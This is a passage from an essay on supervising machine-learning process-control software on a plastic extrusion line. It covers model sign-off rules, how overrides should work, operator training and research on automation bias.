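The number of signatures depends on how one reads the figure of 3.2 cycles per product per quarter. If it applies to each of the 200 pairs, about 500 cycles a quarter, or 38 a week, end in a model that passes. If it counts each of 20 products once, about four a week do. At half an hour each, even 38 reviews would take one engineer 19 hours a week. A plant can spare that time, so the workload alone doesn't rule out signing every model.

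The engineer may not be able to learn enough in half an hour to judge the retrained model. Someone who sees only the backtest score has no information that the software lacked. In the ask-first rule, c, the chance of catching a bad change, would then be close to zero, so the signature would add almost no protection.

A simpler type of model could make the reviewer more useful. *Trustworthy AI for Process Automation on a Chylla-Haase Polymerization Reactor* (2021) describes a method that uses existing process data to generate control policies people can read. The method worked on a simulated reactor, and experts could check the policies before using them. An engineer could read such a policy and see, for instance, that it speeds up the haul-off when the strip is already too narrow, which nobody can do with a large neural network.

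Otherwise, the reviewer has to know something that isn't in the data. In an earlier interview with MIT Sloan Management Review, Chris Couch, a co-founder of Liveline and co-author of the paper, recalls a pilot in which the model's predictions were disappointing. A process engineer with no expertise in machine learning suspected that heat and humidity during shipping were affecting a raw material. The team put data loggers on the pallets, and the extra data helped.

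Gauge errors are another example. If the gauge read 0.05 mm too high while the system collected its training data, the held-back runs contain the same error, and the new model can pass its backtest perfectly. A technician who checked the gauge with the steel block that week would know it was reading high.

Backtests are also weakest just after an equipment change. If someone fits a new die on Monday and the software retrains on Wednesday, most of the records describe the old die. Most of Liveline's retraining follows equipment or process changes, so this could be common.

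### Signing the rules of the test

A plant can instead have a person approve the rules that decide which models pass. The US regulator, FDA, already allows something similar for medical devices. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), it asks a manufacturer to describe the changes it plans to make to its AI, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and their risks and benefits. FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make each change in the plan without a new submission. The December 2024 edition divides the methods into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. Some changes still need a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

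This guidance isn't binding and doesn't apply to production lines, but its idea would work well there. On the extrusion line, the plan could let the software retrain the width policy on new data from the same line, as long as the inputs, outputs and permitted ranges stay the same. A person would have to approve a new sensor, a new material or a wider range. The process engineer and the quality department would sign the plan, just as they sign a range, and the software would be unable to change the pass marks.

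The rules need care because the winning policy's score tends to overstate how good it is. Suppose four new policies and the one in use are all equally good, and their scores differ only by chance. One of the new policies will come top four times out of five. The plant could then replace its policy every month and record an improvement each time, even though the policies were no better. For the same reason, Liveline's pass rate of 78% doesn't by itself show that its models are improving. A plant can check for a real improvement by choosing the winner on one set of production runs and then testing it against the current policy on another.

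The rules should also require a trial after the backtest and before a new policy controls the line. CISA advises operators to begin on equipment built for testing, move to more realistic systems that are not in production, and only then test in production. Liveline's seven stages go straight from recorded data to the line. A new policy could first run alongside the old one for a shift, with the new policy's proposals logged but not applied.

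A third option is to review a random sample of the models that pass. With 500 a quarter, an engineer could examine 50 of them thoroughly. If 10% of the passing models were bad and the engineer caught half of the bad ones in the sample, the chance of finding at least one would be 92%. If only 2% were bad, it would be about 40%. In both cases most bad models would still go into production, so sampling is a poor way to filter them out, but it is useful for detecting that the test itself has stopped working.

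A sensible arrangement for the extrusion line uses all three. People sign the rules, and someone examines a sample of the models in depth. An engineer signs the first model after a new die, gauge or material, because the backtest is unreliable in those cases. The fallback controller can run the line in the meantime. By Liveline's own figures, PID already achieves a Cpk of 3.05, so waiting a day for the signature should do little harm.

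### Qualifying the supervisor

Someone on the shift has to notice when a model goes wrong, however well the plant has tested it. The draft EU annex on AI in medicine manufacturing links sign-off of the model to sign-off of the people who supervise it. If a manufacturer tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, PIC/S wants the description of the model's use to include that person's responsibility. The manufacturer should then monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". A plant would therefore have to show that its operators catch errors before relying on them to do so.

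Published guidance is less specific about how. CISA warns that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It wants them to know what to do when the AI's output is invalid, and it wants plants to know in which conditions the AI gives unreliable results. It leaves the tests and their timing to the plant. A possible scheme for the extrusion line might look like this:

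| What the operator shows | Test | When to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the limits | Give the permitted range, step limit and cumulative limit for line speed, and name the settings the software may not change | Every year, and when a limit changes |
| Taking over | Switch to the fallback controller, then control the haul-off by hand | Every three months |
| Rejecting wrong advice | Judge 40 proposals, of which 20 are bad | Every year, and after a major change to the model |
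| Running without the AI | Keep the strip within its limits for four hours | Every three months |

Most takeover drills should include a failed gauge, because switching to the PID controller doesn't help when it reads the same gauge. The operator should fetch the steel block instead. Operators on Liveline's lines can also bias the system if they think the parts are too thin or too thick, as Couch explains in the interview. They need to know when biasing the system is better than switching it off, and that a bias based on a bad reading makes things worse.

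The test of wrong advice measures c. If an operator catches all 20 bad proposals, the plant can be about 95% confident that the operator's catch rate in such a test is above 85%. The test also needs the 20 good proposals, so that an operator can't pass by rejecting everything. The bad ones should cover different faults, such as a reversed gain, a temperature meant for another material, and an offset calculated with a dirty gauge. People are more alert when they know they are being tested, so the plant should also slip an occasional bad proposal into normal work and block it from reaching the machine. Experiments on complacency, discussed later, address whether such practice keeps people alert for long.

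### Keeping the manual skill

Practice matters most where there is no automatic fallback. At Yokkaichi, an operator who took over from the AI would presumably have to adjust the valves about 32 times in an eight-hour shift. Anyone who joined after 2022 may never have done this for a full shift unless the plant arranged it.

Operators may resist switching the AI off. Couch describes a pilot in which a plant was supposed to alternate four hours with the system on and four hours with it off, so that Liveline could compare scrap, quality and line stops. A few weeks later there were no results with the system off, because the staff had refused to run without it. Couch took this as a sign of success, and it may have been, but Liveline didn't get its comparison and the staff didn't spend those four-hour periods running the line manually.

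Regular manual runs can keep operators practised and give the plant an up-to-date comparison between the AI and the people it replaced. A four-hour run on the extrusion line makes 2,400 metres of strip, so if manual control adds one percentage point of scrap, the session scraps an extra 24 metres. The plant should pick the hours at random, since a crew that chooses its own will probably avoid the difficult ones. If a mistake could injure someone, operators should practise on a simulator instead.

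### When the model changes

An operator who has learned how one policy behaves may misjudge the next, even if the screen looks the same. US process-safety rules require training before a changed process starts up, but retraining operators for every new model is impossible at Liveline's pace. If a line makes 20 products and each goes through 3.2 cycles a quarter, one operator could face about four new policies a week.

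Before it installs a new policy, the plant can decide what its operators need by running the old and new versions on the same set of recorded situations, including a stiff lot of plastic, a worn screw and a dirty gauge. If the suggested speeds are nearly identical, the operators need only a note in the shift log. If they differ noticeably in any situation, the crew should see those cases before the policy goes live. New inputs, a wider range or a different way of taking over call for a new test. This comparison is arguably a better use for the quantity behind Liveline's trust term, as long as the differences cannot cancel each other out. A large departure from familiar behaviour then shows how much the operators have to learn, and the plant can still install the policy if it is better.

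Each operator's sign-off should name the line and the settings it covers, because being able to supervise line speed doesn't show that someone can check a gauge offset. When nobody on the shift has a current sign-off for a setting, the software should stop changing it, and the fallback controller can run the line until someone with that sign-off arrives.

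## What happens when an operator overrides the machine?

Even well-trained operators can correct the software only if the controls let them. If the screen offers only "AI on" and "AI off", an operator who wants to refuse one small speed change has to switch the AI off entirely. A good design offers several kinds of override and makes clear what each one does.

### Five ways to overrule the software

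| Override | Example | What the software still does | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | Reject a proposed rise from 10.0 to 10.1 metres a minute | Everything else | When conditions change |
| Edit | Allow the rise, but only to 10.05 | Everything else | At the next approved change |
| Hold | Keep the haul-off at 10.0 for half an hour | Controls the other settings | At a set time, after a warning |
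| Manual | Set the speed by hand | Calculates and logs, but changes nothing | When the operator hands control back |
| Stop | Stop the line | Nothing | After a restart procedure |

The law has its own rules for emergency stops, which a later section covers.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives a similar list for people with diabetes who use automated insulin dosing. They can accept the recommended dose, give a dose by hand, set a temporary target, check their blood sugar with a finger prick, or disable the automation. Two of these options are easy to forget on a production line. The finger prick, like the steel block, tests the sensor before anyone overrides the software. A temporary target keeps the software running but changes its goal, which is often better than fixing a setting by hand.

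### Switching over without a jump

A careless handover can make scrap even when nobody has chosen a bad value. Suppose an operator holds the haul-off at 10.0 metres a minute for twenty minutes, and the strip stays 0.04 mm too wide. A simple controller for this loop calculates

speed = Kp·e + I

where e is the excess width and I is the integral term, which grows by Ki·e every minute. With Ki at 0.5, twenty minutes add 0.5 × 0.04 × 20 = 0.4 metres a minute to I, because the controller keeps accumulating an error that it has no power to correct. When the operator hands control back, the haul-off jumps by 4%. The strip narrows by about 0.4 mm, to 19.64 mm, well below the customer's limit.

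Engineers prevent this with "bumpless transfer". While the operator is in charge, the controller keeps resetting its integral term to

I = (speed set by hand) − Kp·e

so its output at the moment of return equals the speed the haul-off already has. The same applies in the other direction. The manual control should start from the current speed, not from whatever somebody typed in last month.

A neural network has no integral term to reset when an operator hands back control. The policy that Gu and colleagues describe outputs adjustments to setpoints, so it can start from the current value. A policy that outputs complete setpoints needs a rate limit to prevent a sudden jump.

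### Keeping the software from undoing the override

A minute after an operator rejects a change, the readings are much the same, so the software will probably propose a similar change. It should not propose it again until a relevant reading has moved by a set amount or a set time has passed. In closed-loop mode, the controller also has to reject any command from the software to change the setting the operator is holding.

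Holding the setting that the operator changed may not be enough, because the software can cancel the override through a different setting. Suppose an operator slows the haul-off by 1% to widen the strip by 0.10 mm. If the software's target is still 20.00 mm, it can reduce the extruder's output by 1% and return the strip to its original width, while the screen still shows the hold in force. The hold therefore has to cover every setting that could undo its effect, or the operator has to change the target.

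### How long an override lasts

In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) distinguishes intervention from reconfiguration. An intervention changes how an automated process behaves for a limited time or a single case, and the automation then takes over again. A reconfiguration is any lasting change to the AI, including retraining, and not only a rearrangement of machines. One of his examples is an office coffee machine. Turning a knob to add water to one cup is an intervention, but if that changed every later cup, the next person would get an unexpectedly weak coffee.

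He also describes truck drivers who switch off their brake assistant near motorway slip roads because cars cutting in front of them trigger unwanted braking. Some then forget to switch it back on. His remedy is a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time, then restores it and tells the driver it is back on.

Automatic return works less well when the reason for an override can outlast the timer. A hold on line speed can reasonably expire after a warning. But if an operator takes over because they suspect the gauge has failed, the software should stay off until somebody has checked the gauge with the steel block, even if that takes longer than half an hour.

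Herrmann ranks interventions in six levels by how much planning they demand. From least to most demanding, they are pausing the automation, taking over by hand, temporarily changing a threshold, experimenting with a threshold, setting a change for a future period, and influencing several processes that affect each other. The extruder that cancelled the operator's hold shows how an apparently easy intervention can belong to the most demanding level. The ranking comes from a theory of how people plan their actions, not from experiments, and Herrmann notes that nobody has yet built a complete interface for these interventions to test.

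Overrides also have to carry over from one shift to the next. If an operator sets a hold at 5:30 and goes home at 6:00, the next operator should see the held value, the usual value, the reason for the hold, who set it and when it expires. Requiring the new operator to renew or release each hold would prevent a temporary fix from becoming permanent unnoticed.

Some overrides never appear in a log. In *Switching off*, Boder, who runs a consultancy for advanced process control, describes an oil refinery whose optimiser had been off for quite a while. Operators had gradually tightened the limits on flows, temperatures and pressures until the software could adjust almost nothing. Boder calls this the most common problem he has seen with such controllers. On the extrusion line, an operator might narrow the permitted speed from 9.5–10.5 to 9.95–10.05 metres a minute. The software could then correct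 the width by only about 0.05 mm either way, but the screen would still show it as on.

An older article, Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance*, reports that advanced controllers were running 86% of the time on average in one survey, and 77% in a study of ethylene plants. A controller would normally count as running even if operators had set its limits so tightly that it could barely change anything, so the software may do useful work less often than these figures suggest. Plants should log changes to these limits as overrides and give them expiry times too.

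### Do overrides help?

The best field evidence comes from shops and warehouses. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven decision tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. But the merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones. This is probably because the tool has little sales history to learn from when a product is newer, while a merchant may know why customers are starting to buy it.

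A larger test took place at the online fashion retailer Zalando, where an algorithm sets prices and managers can override it. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024), which was written partly by Zalando employees, reports two experiments that blocked overrides at random. The first covered 32,000 products and included only overrides that Zalando expected to do badly, based on the profit margins it predicted for the manager's price and the algorithm's. Blocking them raised profits. The second covered 650,000 products and included both good and bad overrides. Blocking these reduced revenue but had no significant effect on profit, because the good overrides offset the bad ones. The overrides that Zalando expected to do well raised profits.

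So Zalando would have gained nothing by banning overrides, but might have gained something by filtering them. Filtering is riskier on a production line. If the plant tests each override on the software's own model of the line, and a new lot of plastic has made that model wrong, the test may reject a correction the line needs. The plant can use the test result to warn the operator, but shouldn't use it to block the override.

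*Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers at Alibaba's warehouses deviated from the algorithm's packing instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically by choosing a larger box. Some workers deviated because they knew of a better solution, others because they found the instructions hard to carry out. The researchers then trained a program to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised trial, the rate of box switching on the targeted packages fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The trial changed the algorithm's instructions and did not ban overrides. It suggests that a plant can learn from overrides even when they slow the work.

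In laboratory and online experiments, people were more willing to use a model when they could adjust its forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to predict students' scores in a mathematics test, with help from a statistical model that was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the first study, of 288 people, only 32% chose the model if they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but 76% chose it if they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In the second study, of 816 people, the size of the permitted change made little difference. With a limit of 10 percentiles, 71% chose the model, and with a limit of 2, 68% did, compared with 47% when no changes were allowed.

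The third study, of 818 people, compared limited with unlimited editing. After some practice, participants chose how to make more forecasts. Those who chose to edit within 10 percentiles were wrong by 17.90 percentiles on average, those who chose to edit freely by 20.25, and those who used only their own judgement by 24.50. These groups may have differed in other ways because participants picked their own method. However, participants were randomly offered either limited or free editing, and those offered limited editing did better overall.

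These results favour tight limits, but the participants had no information that the model lacked. Dietvorst and his co-authors warn that large adjustments may improve accuracy when people do have such information. Factory operators often do, because they can hear a worn bearing or smell burnt plastic.

None of these studies concerned process settings, and no published factory experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested overriding them. The closest experiment is *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), which tested AI help with visual inspection on 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland in 2021. Liveline's 23% override rate doesn't show whether overrides help, for the reasons given earlier. The retail percentages can't be applied to scrap rates, but the same pattern probably holds. People improve on software when they have information it lacks,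 and otherwise they tend to lose some of its gains.

### Two nights on the extrusion line

At 2 a.m. the crew starts a new lot of plastic. Gu and colleagues list such lot changes among the sudden, unpredictable shifts that make models inaccurate. The gauge still reads 20.00 mm, so the software makes no correction. The operator knows the material has changed, so he cuts five pieces of strip, lets them cool and measures them with a micrometer. They average 19.85 mm, whereas pieces from the last lot averaged 20.00 mm. The steel block still measures 20.00 mm in the gauge, so the gauge is accurate. The new plastic apparently shrinks more after passing the gauge.

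She is right to override the software because, with the scatter assumed earlier, about 23% of the strip is below the customer's limit. But if she only slows the haul-off by 1.5%, the gauge will read 20.15 and the software will raise the speed again. Holding the speed would keep her correction, but then nothing would correct the next disturbance.

A temporary target solves both problems. Suppose the plant lets operators move the width target by up to 0.10 mm. The operator sets it to 20.10 mm, which brings the cooled strip to 19.95 mm and reduces the share of too-narrow strip to about 1%. She asks the process engineer to approve the remaining 0.05 mm, and the new target expires when the lot ends.

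A week later, the extruder's output drops by 1%. The software infers this from the melt pressure and slows the haul-off from 10.0 to 9.9 metres a minute. The gauge is 20 metres down the line, so the narrower strip takes two minutes to reach it, and the display still shows a perfect 20.00 mm. Another operator therefore takes the slowdown for a fault and holds the speed at 10.0. The display then settles at 19.90 mm, which is within the limits and doesn't look alarming, but about 7% of the strip is now too narrow.

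His hold produces about 240 metres of scrap if it lasts for the remaining six hours of the shift, but only about 20 metres if it expires after half an hour. He might not have made the mistake if the screen had shown that the extruder's output had fallen and that the width would follow in two minutes. Both operators distrusted a display that read 20.00 mm, but only she had taken a measurement that the software didn't have.

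### Reasons and limits

Asking operators for a reason adds little work if they can answer in a few seconds. The screen could offer "new material", "gauge doubtful", "machine trouble" and "don't understand the change", with room for a comment or a measurement. When operators choose the last option, engineers learn that the display or the training needs work. If the override is urgent, the question should come afterwards.

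Limiting the size of manual changes reduces the damage from a bad override. A 1% limit on changes to the haul-off speed keeps the shift in width to about 0.10 mm, half the distance to the customer's limit. Operators who know that the process needs a larger change must be able to get one quickly, so someone must be available by phone at night. No limit should apply to stopping the line or switching to the fallback controller.

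Boder describes two views on how much freedom operators should have. Most plants let them change the controller's limits and drop non-critical variables. A few plants lock most limits, so operators can only change the essential ones or switch the controller off. Locking prevents the silent clamping he saw at the refinery, and when operators switch the controller off, the engineers have to deal with the problem. But he thinks locking may also discourage good operators from thinking about the process. For the extrusion line, allowing small changes that expire after a set time seems better than either approach, because it gives operators some freedom and leaves a record.

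### When repeated overrides should change the system

If operators keep making the same correction, the software probably needs to change. Herrmann suggests that the system could propose an improvement, or that users could make small adjustments themselves or ask specialists to make them. He leaves the final decision to people and wants those who intervene often to take part in it. On the extrusion line, a lasting change to a range or a target should go through the plant's change control, with the operators' overrides as evidence. Otherwise an operator could effectively make a temporary change permanent by renewing it every night.

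The direction of the overrides can help show whether the software is consistently wrong. Suppose operators override the haul-off speed eight times in a month and slow it down every time. If they were equally likely to speed it up or slow it down, all eight overrides would go the same way less than 1% of the time (2 in 256). Overrides in mixed directions would look more like reactions to random scatter. Even a consistent pattern doesn't prove the operators right, because a crew can share a bad habit. Someone should measure cooled pieces of strip before changing the software.

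The plant also has to decide who may adapt the system. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes a German car maker's chassis division that was introducing predictive maintenance software, which warns of likely breakdowns. Operators and specialists worked out together what had caused unusual readings and how to refine the system. Management discussed letting only selected key users adapt the warnings. The account covers one division and rests on company documents and four interviews, so it doesn't show which arrangement works best.

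Herrmann also proposes using recorded interventions to retrain the model, and says that the plant may require an expert to agree to the result. Without that check, the model could learn from the second operator's hold not to slow the haul-off when the extruder's output falls. Plants should retrain the model only on overrides whose results somebody has checked.

Checking depends on operators reporting what they did, and they will report less if a bad result gets them into trouble. Herrmann expects many employees to reject an AI's result only if their organisation backs them. In a weekly review, reviewers should therefore consider what the operator could have known at the time. They should also cover bad advice that operators accepted, because reviewing only overrides would teach operators that it is safest to agree with the machine.

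A plant could also test whether overrides help, without blocking any. The system could randomly set each low-risk hold on line speed to expire after either 30 minutes or two hours, and operators could still renew or release it. Engineers would then compare scrap from the two groups of holds between the 30-minute and two-hour marks. If the longer holds led to less scrap, the operators were probably right to intervene.

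## Do people catch the machine's bad advice?

An operator has to notice that a change is bad before overriding it. Psychologists were asking how well people do this long before machine learning reached factories. Much of the later research builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which she argued that automating a process can make the operator's remaining work harder.

### The hardest part of the job

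A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave them whatever is too hard to automate. The operators then watch the process and take over when something goes wrong. By then the process is usually behaving strangely, so the person taking over needs more skill than usual and fewer distractions. But someone who has only watched for months has lost skill. Bainbridge notes that experienced operators change a process with a few well-timed actions, and that they lose this timing without practice. An out-of-practice operator may make the process oscillate, and then can't tell whether the original fault or their own corrections are causing it.

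Someone who responds to an alarm in an automated plant also has to act without knowing the current state of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes prepared by arriving 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators therefore need an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

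Bainbridge's most serious objection is that asking a person to check the computer's decisions is "an impossible task". A plant installs the computer because it decides faster or better than a person. The person can't follow the calculation in real time, and if human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decision, it may not be good enough to assess it. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it, as the width controller does when its gauge gets dirty.

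The paper is mainly an argument, and it leaves open how often people fail at these tasks. Later experiments have tried to measure that.

### More automation, worse recovery

The results of 18 experiments in fields such as aviation and process control are roughly what Bainbridge would have expected. Each experiment compared conditions in which the machine did less or more of the work. While the automation worked, performance tended to be better when the machine did more, with an average rank correlation of +0.51 on a scale from −1 to +1. When the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, performance tended to be worse if the machine had been doing more, with a correlation of −0.34. Only nine of the experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and a rank correlation shows how consistently performance falls, but not how far.

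The decline looked steeper when the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. On the extrusion line, this would mean going from software that reports a narrowing strip to software that proposes a new speed. In experiments that included both kinds of automation, the correlation with manual performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but that figure comes from only two experiments, both by the same research group in Berlin.

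A complete breakdown is at least obvious. Bad advice is harder to notice, because the software keeps running and the screen looks normal.

### Accepting a wrong diagnosis

Psychologists use two terms for relying on a machine too much. Complacency means monitoring or checking it too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow its advice without checking it enough, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem, such as narrow strip, because the machine raised no alarm. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, for example by accepting a bad gauge offset.

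In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) studied commission errors with 88 engineering students, who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The students spent about four hours learning the system, including how to find faults by hand, and had to pass a test. They then worked with an automated aid that diagnosed each fault and repaired it once they confirmed the diagnosis. The researchers warned them that the aid was imperfect and told them to check every diagnosis. The students could open each reading they needed for this with a mouse click.

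The aid gave students a wrong diagnosis after 5 or 20 correct ones. Of the 44 students who had never seen it fail, nine (20%) accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of the 44 who had already seen a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, only two (5%) accepted this one. Seeing the aid fail once evidently helped more than a warning, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because only 11 students made the error.

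Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had not looked at some of the readings they needed. The other five had looked at all of them, but four of those five seem not to have taken in what they saw. A log of the screens they opened would have made all five look like careful reviewers.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) used a version of the same simulation to study both kinds of error. The study recruited 24 students and excluded one. During training, about half of the students saw the aid fail to raise an alarm for two of the ten faults. The rest were only told that it might fail. When the aid later missed a fault, 80% of the students who had only been warned missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had seen it fail in training. That experience nearly closed the gap between the groups. When the aid missed a second fault,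 22% of the warned students and 18% of the others missed it too.

Practice with missing alarms did not help the students catch wrong diagnoses. At the end of the session, 74% of them accepted one, with little difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which trainees practiced with wrong diagnoses instead. They then checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not check more often while the aid reported no fault.

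Practice seems to help people catch mainly the kind of failure they have practised on. An operator who has learned to reject bad speed proposals may still miss a dirty gauge if the software proposes nothing. Operators also need practice with problems the software doesn't flag.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. This is consistent with the Berlin results, in which experience of failure made errors rarer but didn't eliminate them. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch found complacency and automation bias at every degree of automation they tested, so keeping the software in advisory mode doesn't remove the problem either.

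### Factory workers and radiologists

The most informative factory test took place at Siemens and is reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. Each of the 48 workers inspected pictures of 200 electronic products, and an AI gave every product a quality score from 0 to 100. Some workers saw only the score, and others also saw a heatmap of where the AI had found a possible defect. In a parallel experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions on 50 X-rays with the same two kinds of help.

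Reviewers can catch every error by rejecting everything, so a fair comparison also has to count the good advice they reject. A standard measure that does this is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of wrong outputs that people reject, F is the share of correct outputs that they reject, and z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve. Someone who rejects outputs at random has a d′ of 0. The values in the last column of the table are approximate because they are calculated from the average shares in the paper.

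| Reviewers and display | Wrong outputs rejected (H) | Correct outputs rejected (F) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 86.4% | 6.5% | 2.6 |
| Factory workers, score and heatmap | 96.9% | 1.4% | 4.1 |
| Radiologists, score only | 57.7% | 27.6% | 0.8 |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 50.8% | 17.9% | 0.9 |

The heatmap made factory workers much better at telling good advice from bad, and they took about five seconds per picture with or without it. It did little to help the radiologists tell the two apart, and they accepted more of the AI's advice, whether right or wrong. One plausible reason is that a missing component, unlike a shadow on a lung, is obvious once somebody points to it. This would fit the earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared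 with doing the whole task.

The factory workers who saw only the score were less accurate than the AI alone. Averaged over good and defective products, their accuracy was 88.6%, compared with 95.6% for the AI. Workers who also had the heatmap to check reached 96.3%.

A proposed machine setting is often more like the X-ray, because an operator can't tell from a picture whether a falling melt pressure justifies slowing the haul-off. An attractive chart beside the proposal could make it more persuasive without making it easier to check.

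Newer experiments test this less directly. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, on a simulated formaldehyde plant, a setup close to a real control room. They split them into four groups of 23. The first group had basic alarms, the second also had filtered alarms, the third had on-screen procedures as well, and the fourth had all of these plus AI advice. All three scenarios were plant faults, such as a failed nitrogen supply. The experiment was designed to show whether AI helps people handle a fault, so it can't show whether they would catch bad advice.

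*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) tracked who corrected which errors in three experiments run with AI agents. The human detected 12% of the sub-agents' errors in two of the experiments and 26% in the third. The person didn't necessarily overlook all the others, because another agent may have caught them first. The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense, much as an operator does by measuring a cooled piece of strip.

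In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote software. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. So neither a reviewer's confidence nor the amount of checking is a good sign that the checking works.

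### From the laboratory to the night shift

Studies of student volunteers may overstate how often factory operators accept bad advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that much of the evidence for automation bias came from online workers who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. When experts did tasks that matched their real work, the studies found much weaker bias or none. An operator who has to clear up the scrap has more reason to check the machine's advice than someone paid by the task.

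Other differences make bad advice harder to catch in a factory. The students in Berlin saw a wrong diagnosis within at most 21 faults, while an operator might see one bad proposal in a hundred. Experimental sessions are also short. At five seconds each, 200 pictures take about 17 minutes, which is within Bainbridge's half-hour limit and gives little evidence of how people perform in the sixth hour of a night shift. Her limit applies to watching a display for rare events, whereas an operator also walks around, clears jams and talks to colleagues. This breaks the monotony but takes attention away from the proposals, and the 2010 review found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once.

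In the Berlin simulation, students could also always detect the wrong diagnosis by checking the right readings, whereas operators on a production line with a dirty gauge can't find out the true width from any reading on the screen. A more basic objection is that complex plants are fundamentally different from simple simulations and behave in ways that nobody can predict from small experiments.

The 20% and 74% error rates therefore can't be assumed to hold for an extrusion crew, since even the Berlin experiments differed that much among themselves. It is safer to use the qualitative findings that people can look at contradictory evidence without registering it and that a warning is a poor substitute for having seen the system fail. A plant that needs an error rate has to test its own operators.

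### A check that nobody can perform

In 2022 Ben Green, writing about governments' use of algorithms, argued that requiring human oversight can legitimise systems that people cannot in fact correct. Suppose a plant wants its software to adjust the width gauge, and the quality department objects that a wrong offset would be invisible. The plant adds an approval button. The operator sees only the gauge's own readings, so nearly every bad offset gets through, but the objection now seems to have an answer. The approval step has made a dangerous design acceptable without making it safer. (It has also given the plant somebody to blame, which a later section takes up.)

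Fagan argues in his trade-magazine column that nobody can understand and supervise a whole automated system, and that involving different experts throughout its development would do more good than having a person watch it run. He gives no data, and Siemens's workers are a counterexample for at least one narrow task.

The usual reply is that a plant can design and test oversight like any other safeguard. *Keeping an Eye on AI* judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so an approval button that catches nothing would not count as effective. The framework divides the overseer's work into four steps, and the dirty gauge shows how a plant might use them:

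1. **Monitor.** The operator needs the right information, has to notice it and has to interpret it correctly. The gauge display fails at once, so the plant has to add a regular reading of the steel block.
2. **Assess the risk.** If the block shows that the gauge is reading 0.10 mm too high, the strip averages 19.90 mm and about 7% of it is too narrow. The operator also has to find out how much has already left the plant.
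3. **Decide.** A written rule could require action whenever the block reading is off by more than 0.04 mm, which saves an argument at 3 a.m.
4. **Intervene.** The operator needs the authority to act and an action that works, which here means holding the speed and cleaning the window.

The framework also requires oversight on more than one timescale. An engineer who reviews months of block readings can see a gauge drift by 0.02 mm a week, which is too slow for an operator to notice during an eight-hour shift.

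The framework only partly answers Green. Its template was tested in hiring, air traffic control, insulin dosing and medical diagnosis, where filling it in exposed gaps such as unclear responsibilities. These trials showed that people can write down what good oversight needs, but did not measure whether anyone caught more errors.

Testing operators is useful only if the plant will act on a bad result. If its operators catch only 10% of bad proposals, the plant has to add an independent check, tighten the software's limits or stop the software from changing that setting. A plant that never tests its operators, or ignores the results, is in the situation Green describes.

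People can be aware of automation bias and still accept a machine's bad advice. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) quotes the EU law's requirement that the people overseeing an AI system be able "to remain aware" of this bias. The students in Berlin received an explicit warning, but a fifth of those who had never seen the aid fail still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

### Sixty proposals a shift

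Some of the trouble comes from asking people to check too much. Suppose the software on the extrusion line makes 60 proposals a shift, 1% of them are bad, and the operator catches half of the bad ones. The number missed per shift is

60 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3

or about one every three shifts.

Now suppose the plant sends the operator only the six riskiest proposals, and that these contain 80% of the errors. With more time for each, the operator catches 90% of the bad ones among them. Even if nobody looks at the other 54, the share of all errors caught is

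0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

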